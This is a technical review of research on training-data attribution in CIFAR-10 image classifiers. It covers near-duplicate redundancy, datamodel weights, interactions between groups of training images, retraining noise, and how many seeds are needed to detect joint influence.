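Near-duplicates reduced self-influence to about a third, even though the models reproduced the duplicated answers much more closely. Measuring one example at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had memorised these answers less. The researchers added the near-duplicates themselves and chose the examples at random, so this is good evidence that the effect of one version depends on whether the others are present.

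The versions were only partial substitutes for one another. If any one of the five were enough to lower the loss by the full 1.410, each would matter only when the other four were all absent. That happens in one of 16 training sets, so self-influence would be about 0.09. The observed 0.495 is more than five times as high.

### A near-duplicate pair in CIFAR-10

Meeus and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in images. They trained 1,000 ResNets using a random sample of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed every image's influence on every other. To find near-duplicates, they divided the largest influence on each image by the second largest. A ratio close to 1 means no single training image dominates. They considered only images whose self-influence was above the median.

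The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another training image, a visible near-duplicate, had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The five images with the next lowest ratios also had visible near-duplicates in the training set.

The two images are probably redundant, although their equal influences don't prove it, because each image could lower the loss by 0.668 independently. If the effects added up, the loss with neither image in the training set would have to be at least 1.336, because a loss can't fall below zero. Training on the first image without its near-duplicate would then leave a loss of at least 0.668. This corresponds to a probability of at most about one half for the correct label, on an image that the network had seen in all 30 passes through its training data. A ResNet usually fits its training images much better than that.

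Suppose instead that the loss on an image is close to zero whenever the image itself is in the training set. Write L for the loss with neither image and M for the loss with only the near-duplicate. If each image appears in half of the training sets, as in the text experiment, then

self-influence = (L + M)/2
influence of the near-duplicate = (L − M)/2

These are equal only if M is zero, in which case L is about 1.34. Removing either image alone would then hardly change the loss, but removing both would raise it by 1.34. The pair would be almost perfectly redundant, like the two interchangeable sources described earlier.

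This conclusion depends on the assumption about training loss, and it concerns the loss on a training image rather than the margin on a test photograph. Comparing the 1,000 networks could test it directly, since about 250 should have been trained with both images, 250 with only the first, 250 with only the second, and 250 with neither. Meeus and colleagues did not report the averages for these four groups.

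Their method may also miss the images with the most near-duplicates. With k interchangeable copies, an image's self-influence is L divided by 2^(k−1). If L is 1.34, this is 0.67 for two copies and 0.08 for five. The method requires self-influence above the median, so it could exclude large clusters of duplicates. The researchers did not estimate how many redundant images CIFAR-10 contains.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many CIFAR-10 test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set. They showed crowdworkers each test photograph with the ten training images that had the largest datamodel weights for it. For about 10% of the test photographs, more than half of the workers who looked at them judged that a training image came from the same scene. Predictions on these photographs may depend heavily on one or two training images. However, redundancy requires at least two such images,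 and the study did not count how many test photographs had them.

### Training on 10% and on 50% of the images

Redundancy should also appear as a difference between datamodels fitted to small and large training subsets. Ilyas and colleagues trained models on four sizes of subset:

| Share of CIFAR-10 in each subset | Models trained | Models with a given image | Models without it | Test accuracy |
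|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 1,350,000 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 | 81.6% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 89.6% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 | 91.8% |

The training images with the largest weights differed between the 10% and 50% datamodels. For one test photograph, they included a set of near-duplicates only in the 10% datamodel. For other photographs, they included similar training images only in the 50% datamodel.

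One hypothesis is that small training subsets reveal the effects of larger groups. For example, almost any large subset contains plenty of pictures similar to an ordinary picture of a plane against a blue sky, so the margin for that picture hardly varies and no single training picture gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes lack most of these similar pictures, and the datamodel can divide the resulting drop in the margin among them. Large subsets work better for an unusual photograph whose correct classification depends on just a few training images. They leave out only a small part of the data at a time, which makes it easier to see that those few images matter.

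### Why the weights should not depend on subset size

Take f as a sum of terms for single images, pairs and larger groups, with each image present with probability p. Without a penalty, and with enough retrained models, the weight of image i is

weight of i = c_i + p Σ c_ij + p² Σ c_ijk + …

where the sums run over all pairs, triples and larger groups that contain i. A pair term counts only when the partner is present, which has probability p. If every interaction is zero, only c_i remains and p disappears from the formula. Any true change in the weight between 10% and 50% must therefore come from interactions.

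The change can be very large for interchangeable copies. If any one of k copies is enough, each has a weight of (1 − p)^(k−1), and if all k images are necessary, each has a weight of p^(k−1).

| Images in the group | Weight of each at 10% | Weight of each at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two, either is enough | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Five, any one is enough | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Ten, any one is enough | 0.39 | 0.002 |
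| Two, both are necessary | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Three, all are necessary | 0.01 | 0.25 |

For ten copies, the weight is almost 200 times as large at 10% as at 50%. This plausibly explains why only the 10% datamodel found some near-duplicates. Complementary images could explain some of the opposite cases, though Ilyas and colleagues did not suggest this.

The same arithmetic applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier, even without exact duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues use such a classifier to illustrate how weights spread over a wider neighbourhood when the subsets are small. In the simplest version, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. The fifth-nearest example can matter only when the four nearer ones are absent from the subset. The probability of this is 0.66 when the subset contains 10% of the training set and 0.06 when it contains 50%.

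### How strong the evidence from subset size is

The formula describes ideal weights, but the datamodels were estimated from a finite number of noisy models, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. A weight could disappear at the 50% subset size because it fell below the penalty's threshold, even if its true value had hardly changed. Ilyas and colleagues limited this problem by training enough models that, at every subset size, each image was included in the training data of at least 150,000 models and left out for at least 150,000. But the published comparison covers only selected test photographs and doesn't include the average change in the weights.

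The formula adds together an image's interactions with all the others, so even a real change in weight does not identify which images are responsible. A strong interaction with one near-duplicate could have the same effect as thousands of tiny interactions. The test accuracies suggest that weak, widespread redundancy plays a part. Going from 10% to 20% of CIFAR-10 adds 5,000 images and raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. Going from 50% to the full dataset adds 25,000 images but raises accuracy by only 3.4 points, to 93.0%. An extra image therefore probably helps a network less when it already has 25,000 others, although accuracy is an imperfect guide because it would level off even if every margin grew at a steady rate.

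To test their hypothesis about group size, Ilyas and colleagues simulated a simpler problem. They generated 125 training examples with 150 features, each present or absent, and fitted a linear regression. Some features were present in about 10% of the examples and others in up to half. All the examples with a given feature formed a group. They then fitted datamodels at many subset sizes, using a million subsets, and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each group. The best subset size for predicting these effects was large for groups with rare features and small for groups with common ones.

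The simulation supports the hypothesis in a model where sampling error is negligible. It does not show that group size caused the differences on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had no independent measure of the sizes of the relevant groups. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis and say they lack a precise theory of how subset size affects a datamodel.

### Groups that share a visual feature

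Some joint effects involve groups much larger than pairs or sets of near-duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 50,000 datamodel weights of each photograph to find the main ways in which the weights vary between photographs. Photographs at one end of a component often shared a feature, such as the subject's pose and the colours around it. Photographs at the other end either shared the feature but had a different label, or had the same label but differed in the feature.

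Retraining without the training images that mattered most to a component lowered accuracy on the photographs at one end of the component and raised it on those at the other. A group of training images can therefore improve accuracy on one kind of photograph while reducing it on another, and the retraining confirms that the pattern reflects more than visual resemblance.

However, the researchers measured only each group's total effect, and the independent effects of its examples could also add up to higher accuracy on some photographs and lower accuracy on others.

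### An early attempt with influence functions

*Influence functions for global explainability of deep neural networks* (Fouilhé, 2023), a student's internship report that has not been peer reviewed, describes an earlier attempt to divide training images into groups by their influence. Fouilhé started from one image and repeatedly added the training image with the most influence on the group so far, aiming to find images that had a similar effect on training, whether or not they looked alike.

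The method worked well on an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points. Starting at the centre of one cluster, it added all the points in that cluster before any from the other. On CIFAR-10, the groups differed greatly between networks and depended on the network's initial weights. The simplest network, which was the least accurate classifier, gave the groups that looked most coherent.

Fouilhé also tested the method on a picture of a car with known near-duplicates in the training set. Those near-duplicates were among the 25 closest images when compared using the network's internal features. The influence method failed to find them when searching for either the highest or the lowest influence. As a group, the near-duplicates had an influence between these extremes, so a better search using the same score would also have missed them.

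This was a single example, which Fouilhé describes as cherry-picked. The result resembles the failure of influence functions on the patterns that Tailor and colleagues planted, and may have the same cause. The result is weak evidence about whether near-duplicates interact, because a sum of single influences cannot represent an interaction. The variation between networks could also come from unstable influence estimates, real differences in how the networks use their data, or both.

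### Beyond CIFAR-10

The studies in this section provide little evidence about larger image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted datamodels to satellite photographs, but none of the studies measured interactions between training images on ImageNet or in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Butler and colleagues used a vision transformer in their captioning experiment, but there they measured interactions between image patches and words in a single input. Searching for interactions between training images would be much harder on ImageNet, because its 1.2 million training images form about 720 billion pairs, nearly 600 times as many as in CIFAR-10, and each retrained model would take far more computation.

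## Can a group's influence be told apart from single-example influence and from noise?

A researcher who says a group of training images caused a prediction may be making any of three claims, each of which requires its own comparison between retrained models.

| Claim | Training sets to compare, each over many seeds |
|---|---|
| The group's effect exceeds retraining noise | All the data; the data without the group |
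| The group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects | All the data; the data without the group; the data without each member alone |
| The group differs from a list of the top single examples | The data without the group; the data without an equal number of top-scoring images |

A large group effect, an interaction between images, and a search that beats single-image scores can each occur without the others. If 40 images contribute to a margin independently, removing them all can have a large effect, but that effect equals the sum of their individual effects, and a list of the top 40 scores contains the same images. Two complementary images may interact strongly and still have the highest single scores. A search can also beat a list of single scores only because the scores are inaccurate.

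Ilyas and colleagues retrained without their selected groups and confirmed that over 90% of the predictions flipped. This is good evidence that the groups' effects exceed the noise, but not that the images in a group interact.

### Splitting the variance of the output

To compare single effects, interactions and noise, one can split the variance of the output over random training subsets:

variance of one run's output = linear part + interactions + retraining noise

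The linear part and the interactions make up the variance of f(S), the average output over seeds.

If each image has an even chance of being in the subset, independently of the others, the linear part is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of single images. The interaction part is the same sum over all groups of two or more. An image with datamodel weight w contributes w²/4 to the linear part, and a pair with average (Banzhaf) interaction I contributes I²/16 to the interaction part.

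Suppose two images are interchangeable, so that f is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Each image then has a weight of 1/2, and their interaction is −1. The linear part contributes 2/16 to the variance of f(S) and the interaction contributes 1/16, which is a third of the total.

With ten interchangeable images, interactions make up 99% of the variance of f(S), but that variance is only 0.001. Almost every random half of the training set contains at least one of the ten, so the output rarely changes, even though removing all ten lowers it by 1. A small interaction variance therefore doesn't rule out a strong joint effect in a particular group.

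### What a linear datamodel must miss

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that the interaction part equals the squared error of the best linear datamodel. It also shows how to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel.

Their method trains models on overlapping subsets. It draws one subset at random, then makes a second by keeping each image's status (present or absent) with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The average product of the two outputs is

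h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where B₀ is the squared average output, B₁ is the linear part, and B₂ is the part due to pairs. A pair's term has a factor of ρ² because it survives only if both images keep their status. The researchers measure h at a few values of ρ, fit a curve to estimate B₀ and B₁, and subtract both from h(1), the average squared output. The remainder is the interaction part. The number of models needed grows like 1/ε³ for an error of ε, however many training images there are.

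For CIFAR-10, Saunshi and colleagues trained models on subsets of about 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000. They drew 600 pairs of subsets at each of three values of ρ and trained ten models on each subset, each with a different seed, for a total of 36,000. For almost half of 1,000 test photographs, the estimated interaction part was less than 10% of the average squared output.

That figure makes the outputs look more linear than they may be, because the average squared output includes the squared mean. For the two interchangeable images, the average squared output is 12/16, so the interaction part is only 8% of it but a third of the variance. For a photograph with an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1, the interaction part could not exceed 4% even if all the variance came from interactions. Saunshi and colleagues found that the linear fit was best for photographs the models classified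 confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and much worse near the decision boundary. Dividing by the average squared output would produce some of this pattern by itself.

Retraining noise has the opposite effect. When the two subsets differ, their models come from separate runs, so the noise averages out of the product. But h(1) uses the same subset twice, and squaring an average over ten seeds leaves a tenth of the noise variance. This noise remains after the subtraction and appears as interaction. With the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured for ResNet-9, it would add about 0.34 times the variance of f(S). Saunshi and colleagues averaged over seeds but did not estimate the remaining noise, so their residual doesn't cleanly separate interactions from noise.

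The same models could solve both problems. Multiplying the average of five seeds by the average of the other five would remove the noise from h(1), and dividing by h(1) − h(0) would give the interactions' share of the variance of f(S).

Another way to separate interactions from noise is to use the noise floor that Ilyas and colleagues estimated, which is the error that even a perfect predictor would make on a single run. Any further error in a linear datamodel comes either from interactions between training examples or from fitting the datamodel to too few models. The error from interactions is therefore at most the datamodel's error minus the floor.

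### From the whole dataset to one group

Saunshi and colleagues also derive how far a linear datamodel can misjudge the average effect of deleting one group. For m images and random halves, the error can be at most

2^(m/2) × √(interaction part)

This limit is loose for large groups, but a real function can come close to it. For the ten interchangeable images, the interaction part is 0.00097. The limit is 0.995, and the actual error is 0.989, which is almost the entire effect.

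Saunshi and colleagues point out that the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show no such explosive growth with group size. They suggest that the choice of output may be one reason. Suppose that the log-odds of the correct class are −2 with neither of two images, 2 with either one, and 6 with both. Each image adds 4 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, which gives an interaction of −0.64. The probability levels off near 1, while the log-odds, which are closely related to the margin, keep rising. Researchers who report an interaction therefore need to state which output they measured, because an interaction in the probability may disappear in the margin.

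### The smallest interaction that 300,000 runs can reveal

How large must one pair's interaction be to stand out among 1.25 billion pairs? The following is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not a published result. It concerns one test photograph and makes four assumptions:

- Each image is in a random half of the training sets, independently of the others.
- The runs are independent.
- The estimates come from comparing averages, without a penalty.
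- The estimation errors are approximately normal.

With n runs, each estimated Fourier coefficient has a standard error of √(V/n), where V is the variance of a single run's output. A coefficient of z standard errors therefore accounts for z²/n of that variance. If N coefficients are truly zero, the largest estimate among them will be roughly √(2 ln N) standard errors from zero. For the 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, this gives:

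| Effects tested | Number | Largest by chance, in standard errors | Share of output variance needed | Average effect needed, in standard deviations of one run's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 50,000 | 4.7 | 0.007% | 0.017 |
| Pairs | 1.25 billion | 6.5 | 0.014% | 0.047 |
| Triples | 21 trillion | 7.8 | 0.020% | 0.11 |

The approximation is slightly too high, so noise alone would pass each of these limits in roughly one search in ten. A search would miss a real effect exactly at a limit half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the effect of a single image must account for about 0.012% of the variance, and that of a pair about 0.020%.

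Few effects could reach even these small percentages at once, because they all share the same variance. If the ratio of 3.43 applies to these models, noise makes up 77% of the variance of a single run and f(S) makes up 23%. At most about 3,100 single images could then reach their limit at once. Even if all the remaining variance came from pairs, no more than about 1,600 of the 1.25 billion pairs could reach theirs.

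Strong redundancy in a small set should still be detectable. If any one of k copies is enough to raise the output by one standard deviation, each single copy and each pair accounts for 1/4ᵏ of the variance. With six copies that share is 0.024%, which is detectable above the noise, but with seven it falls to 0.006%, which is not.

Testing fewer pairs lowers the limit. If researchers choose 100 candidate pairs by visual similarity, which requires no retraining, a pair has to reach only 3.5 standard errors, or 0.004% of the variance. Using half the runs (150,000) to pick the 100 strongest of all possible pairs doesn't help, because a pair would have to match the largest chance results to be picked. Those are about 5.4 standard errors, or 0.019% of the variance. Assuming a hierarchy, as Butler and colleagues did, also narrows the search, but noise can still determine which branches the search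 follows.

### Testing whether two images have equal influence

*A Model-free Closeness-of-influence Test for Features in Supervised Learning* (Mehrabi and Rossi, 2023) presents a formal test for pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. It tests the hypothesis that swapping the two images would not change the distribution of the output.

The test groups 10,000 of the models released by Ilyas and colleagues, none of which were used to fit the datamodel, into 5,000 pairs. For one model in each pair, it computes the datamodel's squared error in predicting the margin. For the other, it swaps the two images' entries in the list of training images before computing the error. If the images have equal influence, either error is equally likely to be larger, so a clear departure from an even split across the pairs is evidence that their influence differs.

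Mehrabi and Rossi ran 2,000 tests, using 20 random pairs of training images for each combination of classes and random test photographs of dogs. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 20%. Three results remained significant, each with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and all three concerned the same test photograph. In each pair, one training image looked more like that photograph than the other did.

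The printed p-values don't quite fit the procedure, which would require values of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ or less for three discoveries among 2,000 tests. The findings may well still be real, because the formula for the p-value is conservative. For a split of about 53.3% to 46.7% among the 5,000 couples, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, while an exact binomial test gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

However, a difference in influence between two images doesn't show that they interact. An important image has more influence than an irrelevant one, but the two don't interact. Redundant copies interact strongly even though their influence is equal. Researchers could use the same 10,000 models to estimate a pair's average interaction directly. For a pair chosen in advance, an interaction of about 0.08 standard deviations would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

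### Noise in single effects

Summing the effects of single training examples requires measuring each effect, and these are often smaller than the noise. Nguyen and colleagues treat a trained network as a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the models that the data could have produced. In one experiment, they left out each of 500 CIFAR-10 training images in turn and measured the change in loss on 500 test images, which gave 250,000 effects. They trained a small convolutional network ten times on each training set and used the last five checkpoints of every run. They then used a t-test to compute a p-value for each effect.

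| Training data | Average p-value, varying the starting weights | Average p-value, varying only the order of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images of three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

On both datasets, varying the starting weights hid more of the effects than varying the order of the data did. These training sets are also tiny. One image is 0.2% of the smaller CIFAR-10 set, a hundred times its share of the full 50,000 images, so the effect of a single image should normally be even harder to detect in the full dataset.

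The test may exaggerate the noise. If no image had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, but they averaged 0.692. One possible reason is that the models with and without an image share the same ten sets of starting weights. Variation due to those weights partly cancels in the average difference, but the variance formula also includes differences between models that started from different weights. Nguyen and colleagues found rare cases where the effect was consistently larger than the noise, and they recommend trusting attribution only in those cases.

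Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic about leave-one-out effects, which they describe as noisy rather than broken. They removed different training examples and compared predicted with actual outputs on one test input. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but very strong for averages over many seeds. They argue that earlier leave-one-out tests of influence functions failed because researchers used too few runs.

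Fixing the seed does not fully solve the problem, because removing one example can shift the position of every later example in the training order, and even a tiny change can lead to a very different model. To test the practical consequences, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions rated as most harmful to a vision transformer. Accuracy improved whether the scores came from a single seed or from an average over ten. The averaged scores gave the larger improvement on average, even though each single-seed list was tailored to the seed used for retraining.

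Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found individual MNIST images whose removal changed the spread of the outputs but barely changed their average, and confirmed this by retraining. To capture such changes, they suggest comparing whole distributions, for instance with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. Measuring changes in spread takes many runs. For example, detecting a 20% increase in variance with 80% power takes about 940 seeds per training set if the outputs are normally distributed.

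### How many seeds a measurement needs

The number of seeds depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs on the same data, and δ the true size of the effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the standard formulas give

seeds per training set = 15.7 (σ/δ)² for the effect of removing one image or one group

seeds per training set = 31.4 (σ/δ)² for a pair interaction

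Removing one image or group involves two training sets, and a pair interaction involves four.

| δ/σ | Seeds per training set, one effect | Total models | Seeds per training set, pair interaction | Total models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 | 12,560 | 50,240 |

Repeated training can probably measure the effect of a single CIFAR-10 image only if that effect is unusually large. If the noise-to-signal ratio is 3.43 for random halves, and the signal is linear and spread evenly over all 50,000 images, each image has an effect of about 0.005σ. Measuring an effect that small would take about 670,000 seeds per training set.

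A strong interaction can be much easier to detect than the single effects behind it. Take the cat photograph that a classifier labels "dog" because of two near-identical dog pictures. The margin is −1.5 with both pictures, −1.3 with either one, and 0.5 with neither. If σ is 1, the requirements are:

| Quantity | Size | Seeds per training set |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing both pictures | −2.0 | 4 |
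| Pair interaction | 1.6 | 13 |
| Effect of removing one picture | −0.2 | 393 |

About 52 models would be enough to show that the pair's effect differs from the sum of the two single effects, even though neither single effect would be distinguishable from zero.

For larger groups, the quantity to measure is the group's effect minus the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. With ten images, the measurement requires twelve training sets: the full data, the data without the group, and the data without each member. The average for the full data has a weight of nine in the calculation, so it needs nine times as many seeds as each of the others. Detecting a difference of σ takes about 3,140 models with this allocation, compared with 8,670 if every training set gets the same number of seeds.

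### A decisive test

A convincing test for joint influence in an image classifier would have the following steps:

1. Use one set of runs to choose the groups, and fix the test photographs, the output and the number of seeds in advance.
2. Train new models on the full data, without each member of a group, and without the whole group.
3. Compare the group's effect with zero and with the sum of its members' effects.
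4. Repeat the measurement for random groups that match the chosen group in size, similarity and single scores.
5. Remove the same number of top-scoring single images and compare the result with removing the group.

New runs are essential because a search through many groups tends to pick those whose influence noise has exaggerated. Even if no pair interacted, the largest estimated interaction among 1.25 billion pairs would typically be about six standard errors from zero. In new runs, the expected estimate for that same pair would be zero.

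The new models should also be trained on the same amount of data as the models used in the search. An interaction found in random halves of CIFAR-10 could be weaker in the full dataset if the other half contains more images like those in the group, so failing to reproduce it with the full data would not prove that the original result was noise. Researchers could instead draw new random halves and vary only whether the group's members are present.

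Giving the compared models the same starting weights and data order can reduce the noise. Nguyen and colleagues removed an image by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which can keep every other image in its usual place in the order. If the outputs of two such models have a correlation of 0.5, measuring one effect takes half as many seeds as it would if they were uncorrelated. But the correlation could be close to zero, so it's worth estimating from a few trial runs. Researchers would still have to average over many seeds, because a result from one seed might not hold for others.

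Comparison with the matched random groups shows whether the group found by the search is unusual. If any two similar images of dogs interact about as strongly as the chosen pair, the search has found only similarity, which could have been measured by comparing the images, without retraining. Matching on single-example scores also matters, because the curvature of the output alone may make groups with larger effects depart further from additivity.

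If the chosen group is no different from its 19 matched groups, it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest interaction. For pairs, with 126 seeds per training set, the test would require 7,686 models, because all twenty pairs can share the models trained on the full data. It would take about nine hours at the speed Ilyas and colleagues reached with eight GPUs, allowing twice as long for training on the full dataset.

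The comparison with top-scoring images has to use accurate single-example scores, such as the weights of a well-fitted datamodel. If the scores are poor, almost any sensible search will find a more influential group. When a group has more influence than the same number of images ranked highest by accurate scores, and its effect differs from the sum of its members' effects, it has joint influence that the single-example scores did not capture.
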